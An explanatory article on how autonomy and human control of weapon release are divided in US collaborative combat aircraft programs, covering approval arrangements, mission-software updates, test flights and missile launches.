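# Autonomy and human control in collaborative combat aircraft programs

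## What is a collaborative combat aircraft, and what does autonomy mean for one?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or sensors and is directed by a person, the supervisor, who may be in a fighter, in a larger aircraft or on the ground. The US Air Force also uses the term as the name of its program to buy such aircraft. "Loyal wingman" is an older, looser name for much the same thing, taken from the pilot who flies beside the leader of a formation. Australia and several European and Asian countries have their own programs.

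The remotely piloted drones of the past quarter century, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, each need a crew on the ground to fly them. A CCA supervisor gives broader orders, and software flies the aircraft. How much else the software handles varies by task, and its role in the decision to fire is the most disputed.

### What the aircraft are for

The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), lists air-to-air combat, attacks on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions. Most of these make up for something that a fighter pilot lacks. A stealthy fighter has room for only a few missiles inside its fuselage, so a CCA flying alongside can carry more. A radar gives away the position of any aircraft that switches it on, which is a good reason to put the radar on an uncrewed aircraft some way ahead and keep the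 fighter's own radar off. A CCA can also jam enemy radars, or act as a decoy simply by being there. General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, made the case for decoys in 2023, saying that with enough aircraft in the sky, an adversary has to decide whether each one is worth a munition (quoted in the January 2025 version of the same paper).

The US Air Force wants CCAs mainly because they should be cheaper than crewed fighters, but also because losing one does not mean losing a pilot. The US fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because crewed aircraft are so expensive, while China's long-range missiles and air defences have made the number of aircraft matter more. Air Force officials estimate that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect operators to train mostly in simulators, so that the airframes fly less and wear out more slowly.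 *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) reported that some could stay in their crates at forward bases until they were needed in a war.

This is why CCAs are called "attritable". *XQ-58A VALKYRIE*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the term for an aircraft that is meant to fly several missions, unlike a missile, but costs little enough for commanders to accept its loss in combat. The term therefore describes commanders' tolerance for loss as much as the airframe, and it is unclear how much loss they will accept. The first US aircraft may cost about $30 million each, roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Tirpak's magazine that he would like the next batch at perhaps half the price. Industry officials replied that this would buy something closer to a reusable cruise missile, and one warned that CCAs would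 be "expensive cannon fodder" without a certain amount of stealth.

Attritability also affects human control. Commanders will presumably send the aircraft they are willing to lose into the best-defended airspace, where an enemy will try hardest to jam radio links. The supervisor is then most likely to lose contact with the aircraft in the places where it will probably have to fight.

### From Skyborg to the FQ-42 and FQ-44

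The US program grew out of work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. According to the laboratory's *SKYBORG*, the Air Force named Skyborg, a software architecture for teams of autonomous aircraft, one of its first three priority "Vanguard" programs in 2019. The laboratory and the company Kratos also developed the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a low-cost jet that first flew in March 2019. Australia and Boeing flew their own prototype, then called Loyal Wingman and now the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, at Woomera on 27 February 2021. The Australian Department of Defence's *First flight for Loyal Wingman* (2021) describes it as the first military combat aircraft designed and manufactured in Australia in more than 50 years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Wildly Successful’ Skyborg Will Become Program of Record*, by August 2022 Skyborg was ready to feed into larger programs, and officials had started to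 say "collaborative combat aircraft" for the four or five cheap uncrewed jets that Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, wanted beside each crewed fighter. In 2024 the Air Force gave design contracts to five companies, then picked two of them, General Atomics and Anduril, to build test aircraft. Both designs flew in 2025.

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both the General Atomics FQ-42 Vengeance and the Anduril FQ-44 Fury into production. It aims for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The larger figure comes from a planning assumption of two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) reports that in September Meink added a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, doing "many of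 the same missions" as crewed fighters.

A second batch, Increment 2, will follow and may include entirely new designs. The Air Force plans to narrow the Increment 2 competition to as many as six vendors (McDonald, *USAF Fighters PAE*), and the current phase of concept work could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman effort*). F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to supervise the aircraft from the air (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). No US squadron yet flies these aircraft operationally, so the evidence on how people will control them comes from tests, simulations and statements of intent.

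### Autonomy, one function at a time

Designers assign autonomy to an aircraft function by function, though people often describe it as a single property. Three test flights show how much designers' choices can differ.

On its maiden flight, the Loyal Wingman prototype taxied, took off, followed a pre-set plan, landed and taxied back to its parking place, FlightGlobal reported. Software flew the aircraft, but people had already chosen the route. The XQ-58A went further in July 2023, when its software had some choice about how to manoeuvre during a three-hour sortie over the Eglin test ranges in Florida. Algorithms trained by machine learning flew the jet and solved what the U.S. Air Force, in *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, called a tactically relevant "challenge problem".

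In July 2026, a YFQ-44A, the prototype of the Fury, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert. The U.S. Air Force stated in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon. A CCA may therefore land itself but still be unable to release a weapon on its own. That limit can be a lock built into the aircraft or only a rule set by commanders. The difference matters because commanders can change a rule far more quickly than engineers can redesign an aircraft.

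Firing a weapon comes late in an attack. US doctrine divides an attack into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A slightly different division works better for questions of control: find, identify, track, select, authorise, release and assess.

- Find: the radar picks up a return, and software reports that an aircraft is there. Crewed fighters work in the same way.
- Identify: software compares the contact's radar signature, transmissions and flight path with what it has on file, and checks whether the contact answers a friend-or-foe signal. Either the software or a person may draw the conclusion that it is hostile.
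- Track: software keeps the contact's position and speed up to date, with no human help.
- Select: someone or something picks this contact over the others and matches an aircraft and a missile to it. Software can propose the match, or the supervisor can point to a symbol on a screen.
- Authorise: a person with the authority to do so permits the use of force. On the Air Force's account this step always belongs to a human.
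- Release: software passes the target's position to the missile, opens the weapons bay and launches. It does most of this on a crewed fighter too, once the pilot has pressed the button.
- Assess: sensors supply evidence of a hit or a miss, and the supervisor or the software judges whether the target needs a second shot.

The step that the Air Force reserves for people depends on the four before it. In December 2026, Trevithick quoted Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, who described drawing data from "every sensor known to man", making sense of it and passing the result to the individual responsible for lethal decisions. By that description, software does most of the finding and identifying. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the supervisor still makes a real decision, but bases it on false information.

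The division of labour between pilot and aircraft also changes after designers first set it. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter portfolio, recalling that pilots new to CCAs wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. With experience, they began to say, "Nah, I don't need to see that." Helfrich has a program to promote, and his anecdote does not show whether the pilots were right to want less. It does suggest that how much a supervisor looks at depends on habit as well as engineering.

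### Why a single level of autonomy misleads

The best-known scale of automation comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. In paraphrase, its ten levels are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
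5. It carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it determines that it should.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the human.

The scale works well for one decision at a time, but a combat aircraft performs many functions at once. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. In an attack, finding and tracking a target are mostly acquisition, and identifying it is analysis. Selecting the target and authorising the attack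 are part of the decision, and releasing the weapon is implementation. Assessing the result involves acquisition and analysis again.

A CCA might track targets at level 10, land at level 7, recommend a target at level 4 and fire at level 5, which requires its supervisor's approval. The average is 6.5. Anyone who used that average to describe the whole aircraft would misunderstand its most important function, concluding that it fires unless somebody stops it, or fires and reports afterwards.

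Giving each function its own number removes that confusion but leaves another. Level 5 requires approval but doesn't specify what the approval covers or how long it lasts. A supervisor might approve firing one missile at one aircraft immediately, or might approve attacks on any radar of a certain type in a valley for the next hour. In the second case, nobody may be watching when the aircraft fires. The arrangement looks like level 5 over the whole mission but level 7 or higher at the moment of launch.

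The popular terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" have the same weakness. The loop is the cycle from sensing to acting. A person is in the loop if the machine cannot act until that person does something, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. The supervisor who approved the hour of radar attacks was in the loop when giving the order but may be out of it when the missile flies. US policy uses its own categories, which depend largely on whether an operator selected the target.

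### Three arrangements for human approval

It is more informative to ask what the supervisor approves, when, and what happens if the supervisor then does nothing.

Under shot-by-shot approval, the supervisor approves each weapon release against a target already identified. For example, a CCA tracking two hostile fighters launches one missile at the nearer one after the pilot approves the shot. If the missile misses, the CCA cannot fire again until the pilot approves another shot, even if the pilot is busy or the radio link has failed.

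In a pre-approved engagement, the supervisor sets the targets or target types, an area and a time limit in advance, and the aircraft completes the attack within them. For example, before a CCA enters defended airspace, its supervisor might authorise it to attack one model of mobile air-defence radar inside a box twenty kilometres square for fifteen minutes. If the aircraft detects such a radar in the ninth minute, it fires without further contact, but once the fifteen minutes are over it must hold fire. Silence from the supervisor is normal during the engagement, so the human judgment is only as good as the supervisor's forecast of what will be inside the box. A radar parked beside a hospital would still meet the conditions unless they had been written to exclude it.

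Veto supervision reverses the default, so the aircraft attacks unless the supervisor stops it in time. For example, a CCA guarding a tanker aircraft might detect what its software classifies as an incoming missile and display a ten-second countdown to firing. Unless the supervisor cancels, the CCA fires, even if the supervisor was looking at another screen or couldn't decide in ten seconds.

The Air Force's rule that a human operator decides on every release seems to exclude veto supervision, since failing to object is hardly a decision, but it does not settle which of the other two arrangements applies. According to the U.S. Air Force, General Dale White, who oversees the service's major weapon programs, said of the July 2026 firing that such tests show CCAs can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters could be one target and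 one missile, with software left to open the bay and launch, or they could equally be a type of target, an area and a time limit.

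## How does the aircraft carry out a pilot's orders?

Anduril's YFQ-44A works its own throttle and flight controls while an operator monitors it and can bring it home at the push of a button, Jason Levin, the company's senior vice president of engineering, said in a statement published by Janes. Anduril did not design the aircraft for remote piloting, so a supervisor who dislikes what it is doing has to send another order and can't fly it directly. Human control therefore depends heavily on what happens to an order after the pilot sends it.

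### One order, from tablet to aircraft

Suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to patrol airspace sixty kilometres ahead. The pilot picks the aircraft, the task and the area on a tablet. A radio in the F-22 sends the order over a data link to the CCA's mission autonomy, the software that works out how to do the task. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, outlined this process at a February 2026 panel (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026).

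The order specifies a task and some limits rather than stick movements, so mission autonomy has to fill in whatever the pilot left out. It chooses the legs of the patrol, the speed, where to point the sensors, and what to do if another aircraft comes near. Flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely, turns those choices into engine and control-surface settings. The aircraft then sends a report back to the tablet.

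Jensen described that report as the pilot's way of checking that the aircraft is doing what the pilot meant. A lost message is easier to detect than a misinterpreted one, because no acknowledgement comes back. For example, a CCA that has accepted an order to patrol might switch on its radar when the pilot assumed it would keep it off, and the tablet could still show an aircraft on patrol as ordered. Whether the pilot notices depends on what the display shows and whether the pilot is looking at it.

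Much of an order's meaning may also be decided before take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* described a demonstration in which an Anduril technician spoke brevity codes, the standard code words of air combat, and the company's software then defeated a simulated adversary. The codes triggered behaviour that people had prepared beforehand, and Anduril officials compared this preparation to a preflight briefing. It gives some control to whoever prepares the mission, who may not be the pilot giving orders in flight.

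The tablet may be temporary. General Atomics and Lockheed Martin have both built tablet controls, but people at each company have doubted that tablets suit a pilot flying alone. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, who flew with one, found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about the drone, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. John Clark, then head of Lockheed's Skunk Works design division, said touch screens might be the fastest way to begin experimenting, but perhaps not the final answer.

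### Two kinds of software and the standard between them

Colonel Helfrich told the February panel that flight autonomy covers whatever is closely tied to safe flight. Mission autonomy covers tactics, and Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat". In a test flight that month, the YFQ-44A used flight autonomy to take off and reach a designated point, and the mission software came on only after it arrived, according to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026).

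The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard owned by the US government, defines the interface through which mission software and aircraft exchange information. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, a mission autonomy provider supplies the rest, and both build to the standard. In principle, any compliant mission software can then run on any compliant aircraft. Smith's *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (2026) reports that the Air Force made the technical documents public in July 2026.

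The U.S. Air Force separates the aircraft from its software mainly for commercial reasons. A service that buys both as one product usually has to go back to the same company for every change. With A-GRA, it can buy them separately. When the Air Force ordered the FQ-42 and FQ-44 into production, it also gave mission autonomy contracts to six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It is funding Anduril, Collins and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitive phases, and plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six during the six-year contract.

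Collins calls its autonomy software Sidekick, Shield AI's is called Hivemind, and Anduril's is called Lattice for Mission Autonomy. On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A flew a set of test points under Hivemind and then repeated them under Lattice without landing. *Talon IQ*, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft, has also switched software in flight, from Hivemind back to Northrop's own Prism.

It is less clear how easily the software moves to a new aircraft. On its *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page, the U.S. Air Force promises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months". Ben Bradley, a former F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that a new aircraft would take weeks. Anduril wrote that its engineers had worked with Shield AI's for several months to get Hivemind onto the YFQ-44A. These figures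 may all be right, since the first integration can take months, while a switch between two packages that engineers have already installed and tested can happen in mid-air. The February flight demonstrated such a switch, which is easier than a first integration.

### What an update can change

The split lets the Air Force change a CCA's behaviour without touching the software that keeps it in the air, so the service can update mission capability without affecting airworthiness, as Smith notes. This makes updates safer, since a mistake in new tactics should not make the aircraft uncontrollable.

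Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft is safe to fly, not whether its software picks the right target or responds to "patrol here" as it did last week. A new version of the mission software could leave the aircraft airworthy and still change which contact it proposes to attack, so someone has to test for such changes separately.

Jensen told the panel that his "dream" was to fly a sortie, dislike something the software did, send the problem to the vendor and have a corrected version by the next morning. He added that this "might be a little ways off". An overnight fix would suit pilots who want a problem corrected before the next flight, but it would leave little time to check whether the fix had changed anything else. That matters because a supervisor's expectations are based on how the aircraft behaved on earlier flights.

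The Air Force also promises on its A-GRA page that new behaviours will reach the entire uncrewed fleet at once. In a crewed squadron, one pilot's misunderstanding of a tactic may stay with that pilot, but a fault in shared software would be in every aircraft running that version, so several CCAs could make the same mistake in the same battle.

The cockpit display, however, is supposed to stay the same. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the panel that a common interface should let an F-22 or any other controlling aircraft use an updated CCA immediately. That saves retraining but may hide differences. Jensen said the various aircraft and mission packages are "not equal", so the same command might produce different manoeuvres under Sidekick and Hivemind. A supervisor would need to know which software is aboard, and which version. Epperson acknowledged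 that the software would change a good deal before it reached operational units, and that the Air Force was still learning how to train crews for those changes.

Payment terms will also influence the changes. Under the production contracts, the Air Force pays the full licence fee only if the software meets operators' needs, as judged partly from their feedback. This gives vendors a good reason to listen to pilots, but also to remove whatever pilots find tiresome, which could include useful prompts and confirmations. Helfrich's story of experienced pilots asking to see less suggests that pilots could well push for such removals.

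If engineers put the check for human consent to fire in the mission software, a routine update could alter it. A check in the aircraft's weapon-release system, outside the part that vendors can replace, would be harder to change by accident.

### What the demonstrations involved

Since October 2025, companies and the US military services have announced several flights that tested parts of this chain. The table lists those whose published accounts give at least the number of uncrewed aircraft and some idea of the tasks.

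| Date | Source of the orders | Uncrewed aircraft | Tasks | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 pilot with a tablet | One MQ-20 | A mock mission | No mention of a launch |
| 11 December 2025 | Virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177As | Defend patrol areas | Simulated adversaries, no mention of a launch |
| February 2026 | Operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A | "Various commands" over four hours | No mention of a launch |
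| February 2026 | F-22 pilot with the Bashi interface | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvre, change waypoints, patrol, engage an airborne threat | Unclear, no mention of a launch |
| 24 February 2026 | Test plan | One YFQ-44A | Test points under two mission packages | No mention of a launch |
| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Tactical directives | Simulated combat tasks |

The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics jet drone that serves as a stand-in for a CCA. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that General Atomics itself paid for the October 2025 demonstration flight over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The F-22 carried a computing module called GRACE, which makes it easier to add new software to the fighter, and L3Harris supplied the radios on both aircraft. The companies did not list the pilot's commands. After General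 Atomics announced the flight, Lockheed Martin stated that its Skunk Works had "led and orchestrated" it. General Atomics was competing for the CCA production contract at the time, so it had an incentive to publicise a success.

The second F-22 flight, from Edwards Air Force Base in California, is more informative because General Atomics listed the commands. According to the company's *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026), the pilot used Autonodyne's Bashi interface to order manoeuvres, waypoint changes, a combat air patrol and "airborne threat engagement tasks". The company called the event a "live engagement" and credited the drone with "independent decisions", but explained neither phrase. "Live" probably means that real aircraft flew, not necessarily that anyone launched a missile. Helfrich told the February panel that a recent F-22 flight with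 a surrogate had used the exact equipment the Air Force would field. If he meant this flight, it tested the cockpit equipment more realistically than the drone.

The actual CCA prototypes first flew with mission autonomy in the same month. Collins's Sidekick controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours, taking commands from a person on the ground. General Atomics said the aircraft carried out the commands "with high accuracy", in a release quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* confirms that the two companies had begun semi-autonomous flight testing. Neither source gives performance figures.

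Shield AI made larger claims for Hivemind's flight on the YFQ-44A. Bradley (2026), in *Beyond the Airframe*, wrote that it had "demonstrated full mission autonomy". Shield AI's release, *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), used a similar phrase but listed only mid-mission updates and "initial operational behaviors". The day after the flight, Jensen was still talking about basics such as staying in assigned airspace and avoiding other aircraft. His description is the better guide to what a first flight could show.

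An F-22 pilot first directed an actual CCA prototype in October 2026. Crewed fighters had flown beside both designs that summer, but without controlling them. In the October test, the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A, whose software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to the Air Force statement in D'Urso (2026), *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Of these demonstrations, this is the closest to the arrangement the Air Force intends to use, but it involved only one CCA, and the planned 1,000-aircraft fleet is based on an assumption of two per fighter.

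Larger formations have followed. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several CCAs together and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI dated the flight to 26 October, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Flying several aircraft together tests whether they can coordinate with one another, but not whether one pilot can direct them.

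The Navy had already tried a small version of this with two BQM-177As, jets that normally serve as targets for gunnery and missile practice. Hivemind first flew one in August 2025. In December, two flew over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California while connected to a simulation, in which a virtual F/A-18 ordered them to defend patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the BQM-177As manoeuvred to defend the areas, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*. A Navy official called the aircraft "fully autonomous" and said it was flying beyond the visual range of its remote-control operator. The Air Force prefers "semi-autonomous" for its own aircraft, but in both services a crewed fighter, real or virtual, sets the task, so the labels are a poor guide to how much the software decides.

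Testers can repeat a fight against simulated enemies safely and cheaply, but the simulation can give the software clean information that a real radar would not supply. In the July 2026 test, a YFQ-44A fired a real missile at a virtual target. Bradley wrote that mission autonomy is hard to build for real combat, as opposed to "a controlled test range". Shield AI's announcements of the BQM-177A and YFQ-44A flights describe tests on ranges and over the Mojave Desert and do not mention enemy jamming.

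### Dogfights and machine learning

Engineers can write an aircraft's tactics as explicit rules, such as "if a missile is approaching from the left, turn right and descend", or let software learn them by flying millions of simulated fights and keeping what works. The choice affects how well people can predict what the aircraft will do. Engineers can read a scripted rule and test each branch, but the script may fail in a situation nobody foresaw. A learned policy may cope better with a complicated fight, but its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that engineers can't read as they would a rule.

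The best-known American work on learned tactics is Air Combat Evolution, a program that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019. It used dogfighting to study how far pilots could trust software in combat. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, software from the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The software had its opponent's exact position throughout, which a pilot in a real aircraft seldom has.

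DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can fly under experimental software. In September 2023 it flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 near Edwards. Strauss (2024) described how the fights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A who could disengage the AI. DARPA reported in 2024 that the pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights, but did not say which aircraft won.

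Testers could let learned software fly the X-62A close to another aircraft because safety pilots aboard could disengage it if it made a mistake. The result is less applicable to a CCA, which has no one aboard to do this. The dogfight also did not test everything a CCA must do. The X-62A's software had to outmanoeuvre a known opponent, whereas a CCA on patrol may first have to work out whether a distant contact is an enemy.

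DARPA reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights of the X-62A. The aircraft's learned software and flight-critical software were so closely connected that this work was necessary. A-GRA is meant to keep the two separate, so that engineers can revise the tactics without reassessing the aircraft's safety each time.

In May 2024 Air Force Secretary Kendall flew in the X-62A while it manoeuvred against human pilots, according to Easley (2024). Epperson later listed the X-62A among the projects that would help crews learn to trust autonomy. He also mentioned Venom, an Air Force effort to put autonomy software into ordinary F-16s. As in the X-62A, a pilot can sit aboard and supervise.

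The vendors' and services' announcements don't make clear how much of this learned software has gone into the CCAs. The Belfer Center (2025) names machine learning and large language models among the "driving forces" behind CCAs, without linking them to a particular function. Shield AI calls Hivemind "AI-enabled", and the Air Force's statement on its A-GRA tests refers to "algorithms", but neither separates the functions that use learned models from those that follow scripts. Shield AI (2026) describes first checking the BQM-177A's control laws and basic behaviours, then moving on to coordinated defence, an order that would make sense with learned software, scripted software or a mixture.

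The difference between scripted and learned behaviour matters most after an update. If a scripted aircraft turns too late, an engineer can often find the rule, change it, and test the situations where it applies. Retraining a learned model to turn earlier may also change its behaviour in situations unrelated to turning, so engineers need to test many more situations. A supervisor therefore has good reason to ask which kind of fix the aircraft has received.

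### How the Air Force is testing reliability

Jensen compared the software to a student pilot, who must show competence at simple tasks before moving to harder ones. The comparison suggests a sensible order for the tests, but it is a weaker basis for trust. A student who has learned to avoid other aircraft will probably still avoid them the next day. A vendor can replace part of a CCA's mission software overnight, and some of the tests passed by the earlier version will then need to be repeated.

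His Experimental Operations Unit, which the Air Force set up in June 2025 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works on tactics while the aircraft are still in development, bringing operational pilots into the program much earlier than usual. According to a U.S. Air Force photograph caption from April 2026, one of the unit's exercises at Edwards with a YFQ-44A combined the authority of the service's test and combat commands to speed up hands-on experiments.

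New weapons usually go through initial operational test and evaluation, in which testers check whether ordinary crews can use them effectively in realistic conditions. General White preferred to call the unit's work "operator orientation". "I hate to call it flight test," he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. Jensen also distinguished his unit's learning from formally checking that a system meets its requirements.

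Pilots who fly with the software every week can tell a vendor that it turns too late or clutters the display. They are less likely to find a rare failure, such as a misidentification that happens once in several thousand contacts, because they may never see one. Finding such a failure takes many trials, most of them in simulation, with the failures counted at the end. The unit's arrangement can't replace those trials, though it doesn't rule them out later.

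The February announcements don't include the figures an outsider would need to judge reliability. Helfrich said that both Sidekick and Hivemind had "performed as expected". Anduril and Shield AI reported that Hivemind completed its test points, but did not say how many there were, how hard they were or how often a person had to intervene. Completing every test point on a first integration flight could mean that the system is very good or that the test was easy. The reporter who watched Anduril's voice-controlled demonstration similarly noted that it was impossible to know how much of it the company had programmed in advance.

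A larger exercise can expose problems that a planned flight with one fighter won't. Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that in September 2026 the Air Force was preparing to send CCAs to Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, where they would work with a wider range of crewed aircraft. In Jensen's modest example, the other crews in a strike package of 150 aircraft need to trust that each CCA will stay within its assigned altitude range, including on the way home. Those crews include pilots who have no control over the CCA and may never see its supervisor's tablet.

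After a flight, human pilots debrief by explaining to one another what they saw and why they acted. Jensen wants to include the autonomy software in this process by using a large language model to explain what the software did at a given moment and why. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes one such assistant, which the laboratory is integrating into his unit's debriefs. The assistant could save hours of searching through flight records, but it could also produce a convincing but wrong explanation, because a language model that reads another program's records does not necessarily have access to what caused that program's choice. Pilots would need to check the explanation against the recorded data before relying on it to predict the software's behavior on the next flight.

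## Who decides to fire in the US programs?

When the Air Force announced the July 2026 missile shot, it promised that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons". The same announcement included General White's remark that they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within "pilot-defined parameters", and the Air Force did not reconcile the two statements.

Both can be true if the promise covers the decision to shoot and White was describing what happens after it. On that reading, a pilot picks a target and gives permission, and the software does the rest. Major General Scott Jobe, who was responsible for requirements at Air Combat Command, described something like this to reporters in 2022. A person would "target a particular track", meaning the software's running record of one contact, then communicate with the CCA and have it engage. He suggested thinking of the CCA as an extension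 of the fighter's weapons bay, according to the U.S. Air Force's transcript, *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022).

But the "parameters" could also be those of a pre-approved engagement, in which a human would authorize the CCA to fire on a kind of target and the software would decide which aircraft were of that kind. The Air Force could still say that no machine had given permission to fire.

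In the announcement, the Air Force says the operator maintains command and control of the aircraft "at all times". This seems more likely to refer to authority than to a working radio link, because nobody could guarantee unbroken contact with an aircraft built for defended airspace. An admiral similarly keeps command of a submarine that is out of contact. Read this way, the phrase is compatible with either arrangement. If it did require a working link, a CCA could not finish an attack under radio silence, and the Air Force would break its promise whenever an enemy jammed the link.

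### From an inert missile to a real launch

The Air Force prepared for the July shot in stages. Breaking Defense's *Air Force flight tests drone wingman carrying (inert) weapons* (2026) reported that by February 2026 a YFQ-44A was flying with an inert AIM-120 under its wing, so that engineers could check its structure and aerodynamics before any launch. Engineers then tested the data link between aircraft and missile, and checked in simulation that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.

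The shot probably took place on 10 July, the date on a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's account of the sequence. The YFQ-44A took off from Edwards, the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only as data. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that General Wilsbach said the missile "was tracking the target" and declined to give further details.

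It is unclear whether the missile the YFQ-44A fired was inert. An Air Force spokesperson called it inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). But The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) points to yellow and brown bands on the missile, which indicate an explosive warhead and fuel. The February missile had blue bands, which mark an inert training round (FlightGlobal, 2026).

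For human control, the digital target matters more than the warhead. The operator had no real aircraft to misidentify, and the software received a track, so it did not have to find or identify a target. The missile's radar had nothing to detect either, so the missile presumably steered towards positions sent over a data link. The test therefore covered the steps from the operator's order to the launch, but little of what comes before or after. Australian and Turkish aircraft had already fired at physical target drones in December 2025.

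The Air Force also did not say where the operator was. No F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A until October, so the person who gave the order in July may well have been on the ground. The July test included a real launch, while in October a fighter pilot gave the orders but the combat tasks were simulated. The person who sets the "pilot-defined parameters" need not be a pilot. In simulations before November 2022, air battle managers from the E-7 radar aircraft directed CCAs, as did F-22 and F-35 pilots. Those simulations included missile shots.

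The YFQ-42A fired its first missile in November 2026, also an AIM-120 at a digital target, over the Navy's China Lake range in California. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that this was the first launch from inside a CCA, since the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings. Carrying missiles internally helps keep the radar signature small, which Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, thinks could decide whether the aircraft survives at the front of a battle. Launching from inside adds a step for the software but doesn't change who gives permission to fire.

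Before the November shot, the Air Force also checked that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. Such checks establish that a CCA fires when someone tells it to. Testing the promise that it won't fire otherwise requires different scenarios, such as an operator withdrawing permission at the last second or a target leaving the permitted area just before launch. Engineers may have run many of these tests in simulation, but the July announcement does not mention any.

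### One shot under two arrangements

Suppose an F-22 pilot has sent a CCA to patrol sixty kilometres ahead, and the CCA detects an aircraft that its software identifies as an enemy fighter. The table compares the sequence of events under shot-by-shot approval and in a pre-approved engagement. The times are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

| | Shot-by-shot approval | Pre-approved engagement |
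|---|---|---|
| Pilot gives permission | 30 seconds after detection, for this aircraft | Ten minutes before detection, for any fighter of one type in a set area |
| CCA launches | 33 seconds after detection | 15 seconds after detection |
| Result if the pilot does nothing after detection | No launch | Launch |
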